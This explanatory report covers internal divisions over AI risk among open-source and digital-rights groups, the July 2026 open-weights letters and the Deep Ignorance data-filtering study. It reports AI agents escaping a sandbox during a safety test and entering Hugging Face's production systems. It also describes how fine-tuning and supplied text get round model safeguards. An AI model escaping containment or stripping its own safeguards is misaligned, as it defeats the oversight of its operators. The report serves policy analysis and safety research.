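# Internal divisions over AI risk in the open-source and digital-rights communities

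## The communities, the terms and the risks in dispute

The open-source community consists of the programmers, foundations and companies that write and maintain software anyone may use, change and pass on. Digital-rights groups defend privacy, free expression, equal treatment or user control in technology. The two overlap. John Gilmore, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a leading American digital-rights group, has also sat on the board of the Free Software Foundation (FSF), as Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is* notes.

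Both communities had to take a position on AI risk once companies began to publish the weights of large language models. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, counts Meta among the first large companies to publish weights, with its LLaMA model of February 2023. Safety advocates, the people and organisations whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, worry about what people may do with published weights. Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

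The open-source and digital-rights communities are each divided over whether catastrophic risk from AI is real, whether publishing model weights adds to it, and who should have the power to act on it. People or organisations in one community who give similar answers to those questions form a faction. Safety advocates often treat each community as a single bloc, allied or hostile, but they end up dealing with factions.

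### Where the communities came from

The free software movement came first. Richard Stallman founded the FSF in 1985 with four other directors, and the movement's standard example is GNU, an operating system that the GNU Project developed to give users freedom in their computing. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines software as free, whatever its price, if its licence guarantees four freedoms: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. The movement argues that if users do not control a program, its developer does, and through the program the developer controls them. The GNU Project therefore considers all nonfree programs equally unethical, however restrictive they are.

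"Open source" dates from a strategy session in Palo Alto on 3 February 1998, shortly after Netscape announced that it would release the source code of its browser. The participants liked Netscape's business reasons and, according to the history published by the Open Source Initiative (2006), wanted a label distinct from the philosophical and political "free software". Christine Peterson, who suggested the new term, writes in Red Hat's *How I coined the term 'open source'* that the problem was newcomers hearing "free" as a price, rather than politics. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens founded later that month, supported shared development and welcomed companies. The difference in values between free software and open source had little practical effect for ordinary software, since nearly all open-source programs also count as free. AI models are a harder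 case because a published model can be very useful to other developers and still leave its users without most of what they would need to control it.

Digital-rights groups took their present shape in the 1990s disputes over encryption. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* identifies two main fights, one over limits on exporting encryption and the other over the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency designed. The government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm, and by EFF's account the law required him to register as an arms dealer and apply for an export licence first. EFF sued on his behalf in February 1995. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source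 code is speech for First Amendment purposes, and in December that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on it.

That case left a lasting distrust of state control over code, with "code is speech" as its slogan. The precedent is weaker than the slogan suggests. EFF also won on appeal in May 1999, but the appeals court then withdrew its opinion and decided to rehear the case, as the citation in IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* shows. EFF's anniversary account leaves this out. Patel reasoned that a computer language conveys information to a computer or to people who can read it. Nobody reads billions of model weights that way, so her ruling does not settle whether publishing them is protected speech.

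### What "open" covers

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers often withhold the training data or part of the code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. The weights may still matter most to regulators. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that access to weights is what lets people repurpose a model, and that licence terms do little to stop them. Meta's models, for example, were allegedly used in Chinese military work even though the licence prohibited it.

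Open-source AI is a stricter notion. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must allow anyone to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, OLMo, from the research institute AI2, passed when volunteers tested the definition on existing models, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The document adds that these results are not certifications.

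The two older movements disagree about training data. The OSI's definition asks for information about the data, and the OSI's answers add that developers must share whatever data they legally can. Young's explainer overstates the definition by listing the training data itself as a key element. The OSI wants open-source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where nobody is allowed to publish the records. In its slides for FOSDEM, a developers' conference, the FSF says training data should be free. In a statement quoted by FOSS Force (2025), it says it would call a model nonfree if its medical training data were withheld, though using the model to diagnose disease could be "ethically excusable".

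In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding set of labels for AI models, which OSI staff helped to draft. The ministers conceded that the meaning of the terms "remains contested". They reserve "open weights" for models under an unrestricted licence, which is narrower than ordinary usage. A model whose licence limits commercial use, countries or purposes is labelled "weights available".

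| Label | Training code | Training data | Can the licence restrict use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights available (G7) | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Open weights (G7) | Not required | Not required | No |
| Open-source AI (Open Source Initiative) | Required | Detailed information | No |
| Open-source AI (G7) | Required | Required unless sharing is legally or technically impossible | No |
| Open-source AI with open data (G7) | Required | Required in full | No |

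These distinctions determine who must comply with a rule. The EU's AI Act excuses some developers of general-purpose models from certain documentation duties if they release the model under a "free and open-source licence" and publish its weights and information on its architecture and usage. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the licence must grant all of the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Developers who charge for the model also lose the exemption, and models with systemic risk never qualify, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

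A company that restricts what users may do with its weights does not qualify for the EU exemption. One that publishes weights under a permissive licence can qualify without releasing its training data, although the Free Software Foundation would call the model nonfree and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) might well not call it open source. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports, from Mozilla's data, that half of the ten most-used open models carry an OSI-approved licence, but notes that the licence alone does not satisfy the OSI's definition. If the EU had used that definition, some of these models' developers could have lost the exemption. People who adapt somebody else's model may themselves become providers under the guidelines, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

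Some safety measures also conflict with the definition of free software. A free licence must be irrevocable and must let people run the program for any purpose, and publish changed versions, without notifying anyone. Recall clauses, reporting duties for modifiers and lists of banned uses all fail that test, whatever their purpose. "Responsible AI" licences, for example, forbid uses such as surveillance and crime prediction, which many digital-rights campaigners want stopped. In April 2026 the FSF's licensing manager condemned these licences as nonfree and unethical, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

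The GNU Project's conditions apply to licences. It accepts that developers cannot override export law and requires only that they not make obeying it a condition of the licence. By the same logic, a licence can remain free if a statute punishes a harmful use directly, but not if the statute obliges developers to write the ban into the licence. The FSF could still oppose the first kind of statute on other grounds.

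### Four things people mean by "AI risk"

Most proposals to restrict weights aim to prevent misuse for mass harm, such as using a model to help make a pathogen or attack critical systems. Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove built-in protections by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. Reliable tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive later changes to a model's weights, would change this argument. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had yet occurred, but argued that waiting for it could be a serious mistake.

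More recent incidents are serious but much smaller than that. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam describes a ransomware operation that, according to the security company Sysdig, an autonomous AI agent carried out from beginning to end, and a state-linked espionage campaign whose operators used Claude, Anthropic's closed model. The use of a closed model bears on marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. If criminals can get similar help from a closed service, publishing weights adds less risk, but it still adds some, because the operator of a closed service can watch for abuse and cut the user off.

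Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. In July 2026, software agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox during a safety test and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for hosting open models. Although the agents ran on closed models, the incident fed a debate among US officials about restricting open ones. Supporters of openness drew the opposite lesson, because closed AI services had, according to Nvidia, blocked parts of the forensic work, and Hugging Face had reportedly turned to an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 actions. Open models helped Hugging Face respond in this case, but if the weights of a dangerous system were public, no single company could shut down every copy.

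A third fear is concentration of power, where a few companies or governments control systems that everyone else depends on. People who hold this fear see publishing weights as a remedy, and the open-weights letter that Nvidia's chief executive promoted in July 2026 makes this argument. The OSI's own evidence suggests this remedy is only partial. About 200 models, 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there, and anyone who builds on them inherits the design decisions of a handful of developers.

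The disputed risks also include present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance. Self (2025), in *Your digital life isn't yours*, written for the FSF, points to software that filters job applications and may decide who qualifies for a loan. These harms don't require a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), so a rule that applies only to frontier models may not address them. A single law can still cover both present harms and frontier-model risks. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* summarises the Commission's guidance on the most advanced models as naming risks to fundamental rights, to safety and from loss of control.

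A measure against one of these risks can worsen another. Licensing frontier developers may make misuse harder but also entrench the companies that can afford a licence. Checking the identity of everyone who downloads a model may deter criminals, but it also creates a record of lawful users that the state can consult.

### One measure, different fears

Opposition to a measure therefore reveals little about its opponents' view of AI risk, as the encryption disputes illustrate. Under President Clinton's key-escrow policy, the state would have provided citizens with strong encryption while keeping the ability to decrypt their messages. Privacy groups feared surveillance, while technology companies feared losing foreign sales. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the policy finally failed because of the fear that escrow would curtail the industry's global growth. If the government had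 found a version that foreign customers would buy, the companies would have had little reason left to fight it, but the privacy groups would still have objected.

An AI bill can divide both its opponents and its supporters in the same way. A civil-liberties group and a safety organisation may both want developers to publish their test results, then split when the sponsor adds a duty to monitor users. Partners on a state bill may disagree over preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. An organisation that fought SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier models, may still support the next bill.

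The matter has become pressing. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, O'Brien (2026) told the OSI's members in August that Washington was considering trade block-lists and executive orders aimed at open-weight and open-source AI, and promised to keep fighting for openness. A safety advocate with a draft proposal needs to know who they can work with, on which provisions, and for how long. The question of how long is easy to neglect, but a partner who joined because they feared surveillance has no reason to stay once the surveillance clause is removed.

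## How to establish an organisation's position, with the July 2026 open-weights letter as the example

Since a stance on one measure reveals so little, a safety advocate has to look for an organisation's view of AI risk directly. Four questions cover most of what matters:

1. Does the organisation find catastrophic risk from AI credible?
2. Does it think that publishing model weights adds to that risk?
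3. Whom does it trust to decide what developers may release?
4. Which particular measures has it backed or fought?

It helps to keep the answers separate, because a group's answer to one question often does not predict its answers to the others. One group may accept that a model could help someone make a pathogen, agree that open weights make this more likely, and still oppose a licensing scheme because it distrusts the agency that would run it. Another may think the pathogen risk is science fiction but support a duty to publish test results, because it wants consumers to know what they are buying. A safety advocate who sorted groups only by their answers to the first question would reject the second group, a useful partner on a disclosure bill.

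### Which evidence to trust

The evidence for each answer can be anything from a passing remark to years of work. From weakest to strongest:

1. A general statement, such as a blog post in favour of responsible openness. It costs nothing, and the organisation can reinterpret it later.
2. A signature on a letter. The organisation commits itself in public, but to a text that had to suit everyone else who signed.
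3. A position on a named bill. Here the organisation has to accept or reject actual definitions, duties and penalties, and it usually annoys somebody by doing so. The version of the bill matters, since amendments can change a position.
4. A court brief. Lawyers put their names to a detailed argument, and opponents can quote it back at the organisation for years.
5. Money or engineering work. The organisation gives up something it could have spent elsewhere.

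Strong evidence may not bear on the question being asked. Engineers who build a malware scanner show that they take malware seriously, but their work doesn't show what they think about pathogens. It also helps to check what the organisation stands to gain, because a chip maker that funds open models may believe in openness or may want more people to buy chips. A plain statement that goes against an organisation's business interests may deserve more weight than an expensive project that serves them.

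If there is no evidence on a question, the answer should stay blank. Organisations get wrongly listed as allies or opponents when people fill the gap with what they already think of them.

### Kimi K3 and the reports of a ban

The dispute over open weights in July 2026 is a good test case because the same organisations left several kinds of evidence of their positions within about a week. It began with Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched in mid-July and promised to release with open weights on the 27th. Independent rankings placed the model between first and third in the world, as Uren (2026) noted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. But British and American government testers found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

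On 20 July 2026, Axios reported signs that the Trump administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models (*The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*). Its anonymous sources said that officials had considered four measures in the previous year: adding Chinese AI labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, issuing a security advisory about them, making American companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches, and using supply-chain powers against the models. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. Some of those colleagues had since left, and the sources thought that Kimi K3 had revived the idea.

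The Entity List is a trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to anyone on it, and officials will probably refuse one. Formally, the list would restrict what Americans send to Moonshot, not what they download from it, though Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access. Even a formal recommendation may not lead to a listing. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), an interagency committee approved DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, for the list in 2025, but the administration held the listing back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

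The New York Times later published a report with firmer sourcing, which The Decoder summarises in *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Five current or former officials and industry figures said that the options had included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. But a White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation" and said that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket one, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Both accounts can be true, because sanctions on a few named companies would not amount to a blanket ban, though the effect on a startup that had built its product on Kimi might be the same.

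Senior officials also went on the record that week. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable through covert, large-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), but defended ordinary distillation as part of open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over what he called theft. Axios interpreted these statements as the administration backing open weights in general while preparing a case against particular Chinese companies.

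### The two letters

The startups moved first, on 22 July, when the Little Tech Association, a newly formed group, wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask them not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. The group asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. The Next Web put the number of startups involved at nearly 200, and The Indian Express at over 200. Suhail Doshi, one of the founders involved, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban and that the rest would have to spend their money on Anthropic.

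This letter is useful evidence on the fourth question because the startups opposed an identifiable measure and gave their reasons. But those reasons were mostly about cost and competition, so a founder who cannot afford Claude could have signed it whatever they believed about catastrophic risk.

Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. In Nvidia's copy of the letter, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that a few closed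 providers would become single points of failure.

The letter's requests to policymakers are fairly modest. It asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. It also asks policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation, and to deal with unlawful copying from closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

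What the letter omits matters as much as what it says for coding the signatories. The only attacks they discuss are cyberattacks. They do not mention biological weapons or an AI system that escapes its operators' control, so a signature is no evidence on the first question. They name no institution that should judge whether a model is safe to release. They neither accept nor reject mandatory tests before release, although their preference for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" sounds like a refusal to act before the first disaster. An organisation could therefore sign in good conscience and then support a bill requiring tests for the most capable models.

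The text does not mention China either. A Treasury official could agree with almost all of it and still want Moonshot on the Entity List, which is roughly the position Bessent and Kratsios had taken that week. The startups' letter is better evidence of a signatory's position on Chinese models.

Reports disagree about how many organisations signed because the list kept growing. On 24 July, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August, by then including OpenAI. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 on 3 August. Willison first wrote his summary for a newsletter, so his figure was probably a few days old. That is more plausible than 35 organisations signing overnight.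 If nobody withdrew, a count of 77 dates from between 24 July and 2 August.

The date an organisation signed is part of the evidence for its position. Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser), Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all signed at launch. Google and OpenAI signed after the press had remarked on their absence, when signing was the easy thing to do. Press accounts can be wrong about who signed at launch. Shivam lists the chip maker AMD among the launch signatories, but AMD appears only on the later, longer list.

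### The alliance of 27 July

On 27 July Nvidia and a group of partners formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open tools for finding and fixing security flaws in software and AI agents. Some of the letter's signatories thereby offered stronger evidence than a signature. Nvidia, in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, lists what several members are contributing:

- Nvidia published NOOA, a framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test, trace and audit.
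- Hugging Face offered the PyTorch Foundation its Safetensors format, which stores model weights in a file that cannot run code on the user's machine.
- Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents search for exploitable bugs.
- IBM and Red Hat supply digitally signed patches for open-source software.

This is real engineering work, but it addresses a narrower problem than the one that worries safety advocates. Safetensors protects users from malicious files. None of the listed contributions would stop somebody from removing the safeguards from a published model and asking it for help with a pathogen. The alliance's members also call on policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions, citing Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model after the July intrusion.

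Membership alone is more like signing a letter than contributing engineering work. Most members appear in the announcement only as names, and the list has changed. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), dated the day of the launch, lists 37 partners, not including Mozilla. A later copy of Nvidia's announcement lists about 120 "inaugural partners", including Mozilla, so anyone relying on that copy would mistake Mozilla for a founder. The Decoder's figure of more than 230 members is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's own list, and seems to be the number of signatories on the letter.

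By early August some members were also drafting guidelines for sharing what organisations learn from security incidents that involve AI agents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes the draft, which the Linux Foundation published for comment. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face were among those drafting it. Many safety advocates also want incident sharing, so they could approach these organisations about this specific piece of work.

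Google, OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz signed the letter but do not appear on either list of alliance members. Shivam takes this to mean that companies were answering two separate requests. One was to oppose restrictions on open weights as a category, which requires little of them, and the other was to contribute research, code and models to a common defence. Signing the letter therefore does not show that a company will act on the risks acknowledged in it.

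An organisation may stay out for reasons other than indifference, though. An investment firm has little code to contribute. Google, Meta and OpenAI may not have wanted to join a project led by Nvidia, or may prefer to run their own security work. An advocate should ask them why they stayed out before drawing conclusions.

The signatories' commercial motives also differ. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that any of them acted purely on principle. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, would welcome the price pressure. She suggests that OpenAI may have feared government control over which models companies can offer, because it had just had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

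### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic signed neither the letter nor the alliance's announcement. Late on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement saying that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. His statement contradicts what readers might infer from the missing signatures, that Anthropic wanted a ban.

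Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it for military superiority or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second fear is that AI is misused for cyber or biological attacks, or has serious alignment problems, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, for much the same reasons that Özcan and colleagues give. But he doesn't think stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to launch such attacks.

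He instead asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The industry proposals he praises would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That does not necessarily conflict with Amodei's denial, because chip controls and action against distillation would restrict Chinese developers considerably without banning anyone's model. Some of Anthropic's critics apparently misread support for restrictions on Chinese AI companies as support for a ban on open weights.

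A statement is the weakest kind of evidence, but Anthropic's is unusually specific, and one part of it goes against the company's interest. Banning Chinese models would have spared Anthropic some cheap competition, so its opposition to a ban is better evidence of its position than its support for curbs on distillation, which would protect its own products. Its position on mandatory testing is harder to interpret, because Anthropic would have to comply too but can afford the cost better than a small competitor can.

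Amodei agrees with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputes their claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while defence would take years even in the best case. He says testing before release should settle such questions.

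The disagreement between Anthropic and the signatories is mostly about the burden of proof. The signatories want restrictions to wait for demonstrated harm, and Anthropic wants developers to test for it first. Amodei admits there is a gap in his approach, because testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. An American law alone would not stop a developer in Beijing from publishing an untested model.

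### Coding seven organisations

The table shows the positions of six signatories and Anthropic, based on their statements, signatures and joint work of July and August 2026. A dash means the question can't be answered from those documents, though it may well be answerable from the organisation's record on bills, its court briefs or its spending.

| Organisation | Finds catastrophic risk credible? | Open weights add to it? | Trusts whom to decide? | Measures backed or fought | Strongest evidence here |
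|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | – | Concedes "distinct risks", none described as catastrophic | – | Against premature restrictions | Signature; later joined the alliance |
| Hugging Face | – | As Mozilla | – | Against premature restrictions; helps draft incident-sharing guidelines | Engineering work |
| Linux Foundation | – | As Mozilla; sees open models as a defensive asset | Partly: open communities for shared standards, policymakers for demonstrated harms | Against sweeping restrictions; published the draft guidelines | Work on standards |
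| Nvidia | – | As Mozilla; adds that misuse is not unique to open models | – | Against blanket restrictions; for clear rules against malicious misuse | Engineering work |
| OpenAI | Partly: the world may need to slow frontier development | As Mozilla | US government, with other labs and the open-source community | Against premature restrictions; for a national framework | Signature |
| Andreessen Horowitz | – | As Mozilla | – | Against premature restrictions | Signature |
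| Anthropic | Yes | Potentially; testing should settle it | Partly: mandatory testing, but it names no tester | Against a ban; for testing, chip controls and curbs on distillation | Detailed statement |

Five of the six signatories have a blank in the first column, which is a poor basis for calling them either sceptics or allies. The Linux Foundation comes closest to a position of its own. In addition to the letter's arguments, it says that openness alone does not guarantee trust and that AI still needs rigorous testing, clear governance and human oversight, but it doesn't say whether any of these should be compulsory.

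A safety advocate with a testing bill could ask Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation whether they would accept required tests before the release of the most capable open models. If an organisation says no, the advocate could ask whether it objects to the tests, to the agency that would run them, or to the cost for small developers. An exemption might resolve an objection to cost, but an organisation that rejects any government role in release decisions will probably fight the bill whatever the threshold.

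### Who backed "Pacing the Frontier" as well

On 28 July, the day after Anthropic's reply, employees of the leading AI companies published a separate letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Willison, the signatories worry about intense competition while AI systems are speeding up AI research.

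This list also grew. Nolan (2026) reported the early figure in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) counted 1,273 verified names on 30 July, and Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft signed "Pacing the Frontier", and their companies signed the open-weights letter. The staff signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their employers or establish that Meta, for example, supports slower AI development. The signatures do show that a company with a firm policy on open weights can employ people who take the larger risks seriously, and those people may be worth talking to when the company's policy office is not.

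OpenAI, by contrast, took a position as a company. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI says that the world may at some point need to pace AI advancement, and that it hopes to contribute to US government-led work on how to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar remark on a podcast after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI has therefore backed both causes, but so far only in public statements.

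The two positions are consistent for now. The open-weights letter is about whether people may publish and use models, while "Pacing the Frontier" is about how fast companies build new ones. A government could slow the training of new frontier models without restricting those already published.

The two positions would conflict if governments ever had to use the tools. Uren cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If so, a pause that covered only the closed labs would give open-weight developers time to catch up within the year. A serious pause would have to cover those developers too, and some of the letter's signatories would surely call that a premature restriction. OpenAI seems aware of the problem, since its statement lists the open-source community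 among those who should help build the tools. An advocate could test a company's support for both letters by asking it whether a pause should apply to open-weight developers at the frontier.

### What the US government did next

By early August the administration had mostly taken the signatories' side. It drew up a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the text explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders must rely on such reports. The reported wording also leaves some doubt about how officials would treat an American company about to release a very capable open model.

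The signatories can claim some of the credit for the change in policy, though probably not all of it. The New York Times reported that the administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. But industry officials also expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's planned visit in September, and Reuters had reported well before the letter that officials were holding back Entity List additions for diplomatic reasons. Because the change suited both the technology industry and the trade negotiations, it is weak evidence that either one caused it.

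Chinese models were a separate matter. On 24 July Uren wrote that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, but in August Axios still described the question as far from resolved, with blacklisting, supply-chain powers and a security advisory all available. On 30 July Senator Tom Cotton urged Lutnick to act against American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). Beijing may also limit the supply, since Uren mentions reports that it was considering export controls on Chinese open-weight models.

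The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that an administration rule of 16 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. It requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American export licences, and exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. The rule is much closer to what Anthropic had asked for in July than to the ban the startups had feared. It also burdens chip sellers such as Nvidia, where Huang, the letter's best-known champion, had resigned the week before. It may slow the training of the next Kimi, but it doesn't restrict weights that are already public, which Americans can still download and run.

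## Open-weight developers that do safety research

A developer can publish excellent safety research and still release any model it wants. Advocates therefore need to know whether the research has produced safeguards that still work once the weights are public, and whether a bad test result can stop a release.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining, and later teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The later training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so a little more training can undo the refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. It also reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making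 synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, but attackers could undo the earlier ones within a few hundred steps of further training, each of which adjusts the model's weights once. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. Their team came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models and code, and the UK AI Security Institute. They tested this approach on biology, expecting that attackers would find it much harder to teach a model a new subject than to remind it of one it had already learned.

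The filter had to be cheap enough to run over hundreds of millions of documents, so the researchers designed it in two stages:

1. A keyword search. A language model drew up the list of terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. More than 90% of documents pass at this point and need no further check.
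2. A small classifier, which the researchers had trained partly on examples labelled by experts. It reads the flagged documents and separates those on the dangerous topics from ordinary biology.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training a model.

The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document the keyword filter caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% of those in a final phase on selected material. For a third, they used the same keyword filter in the main phase but both stages of the filter in the final phase, where this removed only 4.96% of the documents. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed a good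 deal of harmless biology.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This technique scrambles a model's internal processing when a harmful topic comes up, and an earlier study had found it the most tamper-resistant available. They also tried a version strengthened with training against simulated attacks.

To avoid testing the models on real weapons knowledge, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. But always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore kept 868 questions that other models had failed to guess from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

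Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well before any tampering. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times what the older techniques could withstand. They were the most resistant models against every kind of attack but one. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model mean no harm and would not notice that they had removed a safeguard.

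### Where filtering fails

Filtering did not stop the models from using an answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it, so an AI agent that searches the web might get round the filter. Circuit breaking did help in this test, and using both methods gave the best protection overall. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search can find the information, a person could have found it without the model.

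Data filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. When other teams filtered toxic text out of their data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs very little specific information to be abusive, while help with virology depends on precise facts from a small number of documents. Cybersecurity may be even harder to address through filtering, since attackers and defenders need much the same skills, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. Open-weight companies talk mostly about cyber risk, which the best available safeguard may not cover.

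Mixing in deliberately false biology to strengthen the filter also failed, and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think the real obstacle is the data. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker would need experts to write something more dangerous. That might stop a lone amateur but would hardly stop a government. How well this obstacle holds in practice is unknown, and the results come from small, text-only models that are not competitive with others of their size.

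Filtering has the unusual political advantage of avoiding the free-software objection to recall clauses and lists of banned uses. It changes what the developer trains on and leaves users free to run, modify and share the model for any purpose. EleutherAI published the models and the code, and withheld only the collection of documents it had removed. Legislators who required filtering would still have to specify who decides which knowledge is too dangerous to teach a model, and civil-liberties groups may well object to that.

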